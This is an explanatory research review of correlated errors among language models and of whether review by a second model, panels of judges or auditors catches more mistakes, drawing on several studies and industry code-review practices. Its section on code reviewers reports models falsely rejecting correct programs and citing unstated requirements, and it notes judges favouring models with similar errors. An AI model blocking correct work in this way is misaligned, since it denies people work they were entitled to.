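The largest comparison of models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

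Using models from two developers does not guarantee different errors. In the most extreme example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of all questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also used a regression to estimate which characteristics are associated with shared errors. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement when both were wrong. Accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, more than the 5 points added by the same increase in accuracy.

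Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often simply because they are right. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

Some of that trend may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that Goel and colleagues also used. It found that every pair of models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

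Faults like these matter more as models improve. If an answer key has 3 wrong answers out of 100, they can account for up to 6% of the errors of a model that scores 50, and up to 30% of the errors of a model that scores 90. Accurate models would tend to agree on those questions. Bradley considered flawed questions rare, though, and they are unlikely to explain agreement as widespread as Kim and colleagues found.

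Shared errors also distort a model's judgement of other models. Kim and colleagues marked other models' answers using one model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted their wrong answers as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it counted their right answers as wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly.

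In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for each model's accuracy. A judge's leniency toward its own errors therefore extends to models that make similar ones.

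### Allowing for hard questions

Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that two models with nothing in common will still fail together if some questions are harder than others. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (April 2026), Kuai, Jiang and colleagues examined whether models share failures beyond those explained by question difficulty. They audited 18 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

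For each pair of models, the audit measures a question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong. It then estimates how often each model in the pair fails on questions of that difficulty. If each fails on 10% of them and their errors are independent, both should fail on 1%. The first index averages how far the actual rate of joint failure exceeds this expected rate, and gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

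A second index covers only the questions that both models get wrong. It compares how often they choose the same wrong option with the rate expected from the other models' choices. For example, if the other models' errors split 80 to 20 between two options, two unrelated models would match about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a match on such a question is weak evidence of a connection.

Significant dependence remained on both indices. It was strong within model families, especially Llama, but it also appeared between models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So differences in question difficulty and tempting wrong options don't account for all of the shared error.

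The audit also had three models judge answers to other questions. The more dependence a judge had with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlations for the two indices were 0.51 and 0.52 on law and business questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of maths problems. Without its extra weight on easy questions, the first index's correlations drop to 0.29 and 0.03 respectively. Weighting the judges' votes by dependence as well as accuracy barely helped, giving 88.2% correct verdicts compared with 88.1% for accuracy alone.

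An audit of this kind understates the problem for someone choosing a checker. If all 18 models share a misconception, the question counts as difficult and their joint failure counts as expected, even though none of them would catch the wrong answer. Knight and Leveson similarly wrote that, for anyone operating a system, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes later became known, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data made almost no difference.

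Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome such as an election upset makes sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction even if they work independently. The errors that human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release varied across types of question in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models may have learned biases that people already had, in which case a person may not be an independent check on them either.

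### Why models might share errors

The most obvious possible cause of these shared mistakes is shared training data. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so the models can all learn the same popular misconception, or the same false citation that many websites have copied.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can pass on errors more directly. Kuai and colleagues cite evidence that distilled models keep recognisable traces of the original model. Distillation could also explain near-identical models from different companies, though outsiders can't easily confirm this.

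Similar tuning may also play a part. After the initial training, developers adjust their models to follow instructions, often with examples that other models have written. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Changing the architecture seems to help less. In their preliminary analysis, Mamba models, which have a different internal design from most language models, did not appear different enough to solve the problem.

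Finally, a question may have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the rest. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each without showing it the accompanying passage. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. For one of these three, it kept its strong preference even when Bradley showed it only the answer options. Models don't need a shared history to make the same error in this way, just as the students at two universities didn't need one to overlook the angle of 180 degrees.

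These studies don't show how much each cause contributes. Measuring that would require models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text, but commercial models differ in many. The cause matters because it affects which checker works best. A model with separate training data might catch an error that came from copied text. If the error came from a tempting wrong option, that model would probably make the same error, and a rule-based lookup would be a better check.

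### Mistakes particular to one model

Not all the evidence points to shared error. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested models on a task much closer to real checking. A model received a long research report, or the full record of an AI agent's work on a piece of software, and had to decide whether the work met a single requirement. People had labelled all 2,458 cases.

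Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best models at checking requirements, but they made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for software. Peng and colleagues concluded that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the requirement is to check.

The models also differed in how strict they were. On software, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient and often accepted partial or near matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

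The 16% overlap is consistent with the 60% on the leaderboard because the two figures measure different things. The overlap measures how often the models fail on the same cases. The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. For yes-or-no questions, this rate is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

Most of each model's mistakes are its own, but the models' errors overlap much more than independent errors would. If overlap is defined in the usual way, as the number of shared errors divided by the number of cases that either model gets wrong, independent errors at the three models' error rates would produce an overlap of about 4% for research reports and 7% for software. The measured overlap is three to four times as high. That means that when one model is wrong about a research report, another is wrong about the same case roughly 28% of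 the time, compared with an error rate of about 7% overall.

Two checkers can also seem more independent than they are if one is strict and the other lenient. A strict model mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so their errors rarely coincide, even if both have the same gaps in knowledge. If the concern is wrong outputs getting through, only the overlap between false acceptances matters. On software, that overlap could be considerably higher for Gemini and Claude, which are both lenient, than the average suggests.

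The type of task probably explains part of the remaining difference. Multiple-choice questions mostly test what a model knows, and models that learned from similar text tend to lack the same facts. Question writers also usually choose wrong options that are tempting. Checking a requirement against records that average 49,000 tokens depends more on finding the relevant passage and deciding how literally to read the requirement. Models may miss different passages, and their developers may have tuned them to be more or less strict.

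But models can still make the same mistakes when they check other models' work. Iyengar's eight judges accepted many of the same wrong maths answers. Judging a maths solution requires much of the same knowledge as producing one, so this result fits the explanation based on knowledge better than one based only on whether a model is answering or checking. The dependence that Kuai and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions also predicted judges' mistakes on written maths answers, so some of it carries over from one task to another.

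The comparison is also uneven because many of the models in the leaderboard studies are years older than the three that Peng and colleagues compared, and because the studies use different measures. A fair test would give the same models both kinds of task and report their joint errors with the same measure.

If models make the same mistakes because of what they have learned, a second model should help the charity more with some parts of its housing briefing than with others. Two models may well both classify a plausible invented article as real, because that judgement depends on what they have learned. They are more likely to differ on whether a passage they are given supports a claim. Correlated errors would also lower a larger panel's effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent votes that would carry the same information.

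## What review by a second model adds

Models from different developers share many errors but not all, so a second model will usually catch some mistakes the first one missed. The first model would probably catch some of them too if it reviewed the work again. The benefit of using a second model is therefore how many more errors it finds than the first model would on another pass.

### Separating the possible causes

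Suppose the housing charity sends its briefing to another company's model, which flags the invented article. This review differs from the first model's own review in several ways. The second model has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from training on different material. It started in a new session, without the conversation that produced the briefing. It may be better at finding errors, whoever made them. It may also have received different information, such as the briefing without the charity's original request.

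The cause matters because if the improvement came from the new session, the charity could open one with the model it already has, at no extra cost. If the outside model is stronger, the charity might do better using it for every review or having it write the briefing. The charity needs two models only if the difference in their training helps.

To test whether a second model catches more errors because it is more capable or because it is different, each model should review both its own work and the other's. If models A and B each find 30% of the errors in their own work and 50% of those in the other's, having a different reviewer helps. If A finds 50% of the errors in both sets of work and B finds 30% in both, A is just the better reviewer.

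The test must also compare equal numbers of reviews. A model doesn't report the same problems every time, so almost any second review adds something. Finding three new errors with an outside model is a good result only if another review by the first model would have found fewer.

Everyday comparisons rarely meet these conditions. A developer writing for Shopware, an e-commerce software company, compared several models as reviewers but could not interpret the results. OpenAI's Codex had a memory feature on and may have recognised code from its own earlier sessions, while the Claude reviewers had the project's notes. When the Claude reviewers caught a bug, it was unclear whether they had examined the code differently or had better notes. Without a complete list of the bugs, nobody could count the ones that every reviewer missed.

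### Song's experiment

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separated some of these causes. The experiment reused the 30 pieces of work from Song's earlier study of fresh-context review: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and planted 150 errors in them, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

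Song compared ten ways of reviewing this work and ran each one three times per piece, for a total of 900 sessions. Claude was the reviewer in four of the ways, and GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models was the reviewer in the other six. Song later excluded 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 Claude sessions with unverifiable records.

The main measure was again F1, which combines the share of planted errors found (recall) with the share of reports that match one (precision):

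F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a piece of work contains five planted errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, two of which match planted errors, its precision is 25% (two of eight), its recall is 40% (two of five), and its F1 is 31%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything, which lowers precision, or by reporting only one obvious error, which lowers recall. Song calculated F1 for each session and averaged the results.

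| Reviewer | What it saw | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
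| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | Request and work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, original session, second review | Whole conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh-context review by Claude was not statistically significant. The sample of 30 pieces of work was too small to tell the two apart, so they may still differ in quality. None of the other outside conditions differed significantly from Claude's fresh-context review either.

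Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the session that produced it. Flash's reports were the most precise, but it found the fewest errors. A model from a different developer is therefore not automatically a better reviewer. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash was larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude.

The information given to the reviewer may matter about as much as the choice of model. In a new session, Claude's F1 was 4.8 points higher when it wasn't shown the original request. Both Gemini models also scored higher without the request, though GPT-5.4 did not. None of these differences is well established. But if a test gave the request to one model and not to another, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the request for an effect of the model.

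### Two reviews by one model or one by each

The strongest result in favour of a second model comes from comparing pairs of reviews in which each reviewer saw only the work. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

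Song's counts also show how many errors each second review found that the first had missed, which is close to what a buyer of a second checker needs to know. The first Claude review found 56 errors and missed 94. Of those 94, GPT-5.4 found 29 and another Claude review found 8.

GPT-5.4 was worse at finding errors that Claude had missed than at finding errors in general. It found 43% of all the planted errors, so if its misses had been independent of Claude's, it would have found about 40 of the 94 that Claude missed. It found 29, leaving 65 that neither model found. A third review by Gemini 2.5 Pro found just two of those, which raised the share of planted errors found by at least one model to 58.0%.

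The comparison with two Claude reviews also reflects GPT-5.4's greater strength as a reviewer. The three rounds of fresh-context reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second Claude review in the pair was much weaker than GPT-5.4's, which found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are a fairer comparison for the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where neither had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from having one strong reviewer, whichever model did the other review.

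The models may also have looked for different things. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The figure was 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session, and 37% for Claude and Gemini Flash. But the overlap will also be lower if one reviewer finds more errors than the other, even if both look for the same things.

The rankings also differed by type of work. On programs, Claude in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it. All six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions on tutorials, so a fluke in one condition is unlikely to explain the difference. Song suggests that Claude may understand the structure of its own code better, while an outside model may bring different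 expectations to a document. The study had ten pieces of each type and no significance tests, so its results are a reason to test reviewers separately on code and prose but are not yet enough to support a rule for choosing them.

### How far to trust these figures

Planted errors are a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes. A model may accept its own mistake in review for the same reason that it made the mistake, but Claude had already identified the errors it planted on request as wrong. The experiment may therefore understate how much an outside model helps with real mistakes.

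A program scored each report by comparing it with the planted errors and awarding points for matching locations and keywords, and nobody checked the scores by hand. A report that named the right line could get credit even if it described a different problem. If a report identified a real error that Claude had made by accident, it counted as a false alarm. The planted errors were described in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews in the first round were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct reports. That would exaggerate the benefit of the outside model.

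The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so Song describes them as unverified. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and no record shows which directory that was. None of its reports mentioned the answer files, but it may still have had access to them. Because Claude wrote everything, the experiment can't show whether Claude would have had the same advantage when reviewing GPT-5.4's work.

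Song also recalculated the comparison from published results on ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which models look for errors in answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When a review by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of two reviews by the original model, the share of errors found rose by 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2). This test used natural mistakes, but the models are old, and the two same-model reviews differed only in the wording of the prompt. The result doesn't clearly support the larger gain on planted errors, but it doesn't refute it either.

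### A larger model or more roles

Instead of paying for a second review, a developer can pay for a larger model or for several copies of one model with different roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 factual claims. Every model received the same evidence about each claim and had to classify the claim as supported, refuted, disputed by conflicting evidence, or impossible to judge from the evidence.

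In the procedure with several roles, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings with quotations from the evidence, and a program checks that the quotations appear there. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as the model that proposed the finding, and derives a verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepts none, the Tribunal abstains.

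A single Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly. The Tribunal, with the same model in every role, got 164 right and used more than four times as many tokens. It was slightly more accurate when it reached a verdict, but it abstained on 132 claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the single judge's answer when it abstained, produced 195 correct answers. Asking the single judge five times and taking the majority answer produced 196 with a similar number of tokens, so the roles added no measurable accuracy.

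The larger models did worse than the 9B model. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model got 156 claims right, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, got 157. They were about as accurate as the 9B model when they gave a definite answer, but they answered far more often that the evidence was insufficient. One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences without naming the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while both larger models answered that the evidence was insufficient.

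This result may not apply to other settings. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of every model, and switched off reasoning. A prompt that explained how much evidence was enough might have changed the ranking.

Replacing the Tribunal's auditor with a model from another family didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the 27B Qwen judge's. With a 27B Qwen auditor, the Tribunal was wrong on 24 of the 52 claims that the judge got wrong and on which the Tribunal reached a verdict. With a Gemma auditor, it was wrong on 32 of 59 such claims, a slightly higher share, though the difference could be chance.

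The change did not help because the two large models made errors that were too similar. On a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors on exactly the same claims, the large Qwen and Gemma judges scored 0.78, while the two sizes of Qwen scored 0.52. The large Qwen's errors therefore overlapped less with those of a smaller model from the same developer than with those of a similar-sized model from another company.

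The auditor also had much more influence than the models that proposed findings. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models made the proposals. A developer who can choose only one model carefully should choose the one that decides the outcome, based on its measured errors on similar work, because a model's errors here could not be predicted from its size or maker.

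### Auditing another model's reasoning

A reviewer may see the first model's reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning could help the reviewer find the step that went wrong, but could also persuade it to repeat the mistake. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities with questions that contained a misleading cue. Some cues were claims that a majority or a group of experts favoured a wrong option. Others were irrelevant information, or a statement from the user that a wrong option seemed right.

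Qwen2.5-72B answered first. A model from another developer then received the question, including the cue, along with Qwen's full reasoning and answer. This second model gave the final answer without being warned that the question might be misleading. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. Each share is based on 200 questions.

| Who gave the final answer | Majority cue | Expert cue | Irrelevant information | User's opinion |
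|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, with no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as auditor | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as auditor | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

Adding the auditor lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations, though three of these drops were small enough to be chance. GPT-4o was the best auditor for the majority and expert cues, and GLM-5 was the best for the user's opinion. Choosing the auditor by type of cue gave 88.4% correct answers on questions held back for testing, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no audit. But this requires knowing in advance how a question is misleading, and users rarely know that.

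Answering alone, Kimi correctly answered 87.5% of the questions with a majority cue, more than any other model. After reading Qwen's reasoning, it correctly answered 40.0%, less than half of either model's score alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a bias and correcting another model's bias are separate abilities. But the prompt may explain part of the drop. Their published audit instructions ask for an answer of "A or B", while questions in this test, MMLU-Pro, can have up to ten options. If they used the same instructions for these questions, some auditors may have chosen only between A and B.

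When the user had suggested a wrong answer, GLM-5 improved on Qwen by 23.5 points as an auditor. Nearly all of that improvement came from using a model that was more resistant to the suggestion, since GLM-5 scored 89.0% on those questions as an auditor and 88.5% without seeing Qwen's work. GPT-4o is better evidence for auditing, because with the majority and expert cues it did better as an auditor than either it or Qwen did alone.

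The study concludes that the auditor should be a different model, but it did not test Qwen2.5-72B as an auditor of its own reasoning. Its only comparison within the Qwen family had the 72B model audit a much smaller one. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, the 72B model got 72.5% right as auditor, 7 points more than it got alone and more than GPT-4o got when auditing the 72B model. A second look, or an extra set of reasoning, may therefore help even without a model from another developer.

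Together with the fact-checking study, this suggests that the last model in a sequence has a disproportionate effect. When Wang and colleagues passed questions with a majority cue through six models, accuracy was 39.0% with Kimi last and 83.5% when they reversed the order so that Qwen was last. These figures are almost the same as the results for Kimi auditing Qwen and for Qwen alone, respectively, so the other reviews seem to have made little difference. One way to reduce the risk of persuasion is to have the reviewer answer the question before it sees the first model's answer.

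### Reviewers that reject correct work

A second model also adds false alarms, which matter most when it can block work or trigger automatic changes. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this with more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one with a known bug. Five models read each program and its requirements and judged, without running the program, whether it met them.

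The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval. α is the false rejection rate, β is the false acceptance rate, and J is 1 − α − β.

| Model | α, yes or no | β, yes or no | J, yes or no | α, with explanation and fix | β, with explanation and fix | J, with explanation and fix |
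|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.71 | 73.2% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.71 | 36.0% | 0.6% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 8.5% | 0.66 | 34.1% | 5.5% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 6.7% | 0.57 | 48.8% | 4.9% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 17.1% | 0.26 | 84.1% | 6.1% | 0.10 |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made all five models accept fewer faulty programs but reject many more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. The effect was most extreme for GPT-4o, which accepted four fewer faulty programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. One possible reason is that asking for a fix implies that the program is faulty.

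When the models rejected correct code, the most common reason given was faulty logic (48% of 4,190 false rejections), usually without an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated. When the models rejected faulty code, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the test. A developer who trusts the explanation may therefore repair the wrong thing.

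Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their system ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something. On HumanEval, average α across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while β rose slightly for most of them. These conditions favoured the method, because the benchmark's tests already accepted the correct programs. A team with tests that good could run them first and ask a model only about what they don't cover. The study still supports the more modest practice of requiring a reviewer to back its objection with an input on which the program fails.

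These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may reject less correct code. But outside reviewers also raise false alarms because they lack some of the generator's knowledge. In Song's experiment, a keyword search classified 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms as the result of such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer reported that an unfamiliar feature or tool didn't exist. The outside models also labelled 55% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28% for Claude, so a severe label is a poor guide to which reports to check first.

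### Three cases from practice

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that coding models produce more code than people can examine thoroughly. Software companies have adopted model reviewers for this reason, but they differ on whether the reviewers should come from more than one developer.

Anthropic uses only its own model to review code. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents reviews nearly every proposed change at the company. The public version of this system, described in *Code Review*, reads each change in the context of the whole codebase and posts comments, but doesn't approve or block changes. Three Anthropic employees, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the internal process to a spellchecker because Claude reviews and corrects most changes before anyone asks a person to look at them.

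paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post, summarises that process. Claude runs the tests, and a copy of it reviews the change in a fresh context. Several agents then search for bugs, others vote on each reported bug, and a separate review looks for security problems. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no people, one or two. Every model reviewer is Claude. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

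That is a good record, but it doesn't show how a mixed set of reviewers would have done. The figures also reflect tests, staged releases and improvements in the model that writes the code. A reversal happens only when someone notices a problem, so the share is weak evidence about errors nobody has found.

The same developer has a model from another company review changes after Claude does, and checked five weeks of logs to see what these second reviews had found. In 51 cases, Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of these, the outside model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, or a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the outside models' reports were wrong.

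These 29 reviews provide far less independent evidence than reviews of 29 separate changes would. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the reviews. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude did its own reviews at medium effort. It also decided which of the outside reports were correct, so it may have dismissed real bugs that it didn't understand.

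Most importantly, paddo didn't run Claude a second time for comparison. In Song's experiment, a second Claude session found some errors that the first had missed, though far fewer than GPT-5.4 did. The log shows that Claude's review left serious bugs and that it was worth having another model review the code, but not how many of those bugs Claude would have found in a second review.

The developer has some separate evidence that running Claude again would leave certain errors in place. In replays of past programming tasks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But these were failures in writing code, and when reviewing code, a model may still notice problems it tends to create. On one task, models from every company failed.

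*How we got four rival AI labs to fight*, from the makers of the image-generation program ComfyUI, describes a system in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot each review a code change twice. One review looks for faults on the assumption that the code is broken, and the other looks for unusual inputs that would make working code fail. A Claude model then checks the eight reviews against the files, discards findings it classifies as false and posts at most ten. By June 2026, the team had used the system on about 110 changes to its cloud platform, for a flat $200 a month.

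Some of its examples favour a mixed group of models. In one code change, only Claude noticed that an image service accepted a single image where the code allowed several, and only OpenAI's model noticed that the code ignored a user's content-moderation setting. In another case, four reviews by models from three companies flagged the same sorting error in a change that two people had approved.

Claude found one of the two bugs in the first example, so a group of Claude models might well have found it too, although Comfy's author argues that four models from one company would have missed both. The author acknowledges that nobody has compared the system with repeated reviews by one strong model, or tested it on a benchmark or in a controlled experiment. The final judge is also a Claude model, so it may favour Claude's reports, and a bug that only another company's model can recognise is kept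 only if this judge accepts it.

Any of these teams could run the missing comparison on their own work. For each change in a sample, they would get one extra review from the first model and one from an outside model, hide which model wrote each report, and have a person confirm the bugs. Anthropic already tests changes to its reviewer on a collection of past incidents, according to paddo, but that collection would be a biased test of a second model. Incidents are bugs that got past the existing reviewers, all of them Claude, so the collection leaves out bugs that Claude catches and others would miss. A fairer test would use randomly chosen changes that people had examined closely, whether or not they had caused an incident.

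## Voting and averaging across several models

If a second model catches some errors that the first missed, a larger group might catch more. In a panel, several models review the same work and their verdicts are combined, usually by majority vote for yes-or-no verdicts and by averaging for scores.

The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three voters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such voters the majority is right 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more voters join.

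The theorem requires that each voter be right more than half the time and that the voters' errors be independent. If three independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting also doesn't help when three voters who are each right 80% of the time always give the same answer, because their majority is still right 80% of the time.

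### How many votes a panel is worth

Real panels fall between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics shows roughly where. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the variance of one vote's score and φ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average score of k judges then has a variance of

V(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

The average of n independent votes would have a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

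n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When φ is 0, k judges count as k independent votes, and when φ is 1, they count as one. For any value in between, n cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges are added. The table uses φ = 0.391, a value measured on a real panel.

| Judges | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often a majority is right, because it depends only on how pairs of judges overlap. Take three judges who each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, with every pair wrong together on 8. Then φ is 0.25 and the panel is worth two votes. But the overlaps can fall in different places:

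| Where the overlaps fall | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same 8 questions | 8 | 0 | 36 | 92% |
| On different questions for each pair | 0 | 24 | 12 | 76% |

In the first case, the majority vote is more accurate than that of three independent voters would be. In the second, it is less accurate than a single judge, because two judges who share an error outvote the third. A low effective number is therefore a reason to doubt a panel's accuracy, but only testing its combined verdicts on a given task can show how accurate it is.

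### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made both measurements on a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models did natural language inference on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads one statement and decides whether a second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better accounts for what happened between two observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the right answer.

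On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, so 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

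To estimate how well voting would work if the judges voted independently, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and disagreed. Kohli then used those rates to simulate each judge's votes independently of the others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
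| Accuracy if they voted independently (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective votes of ten people (simulated) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

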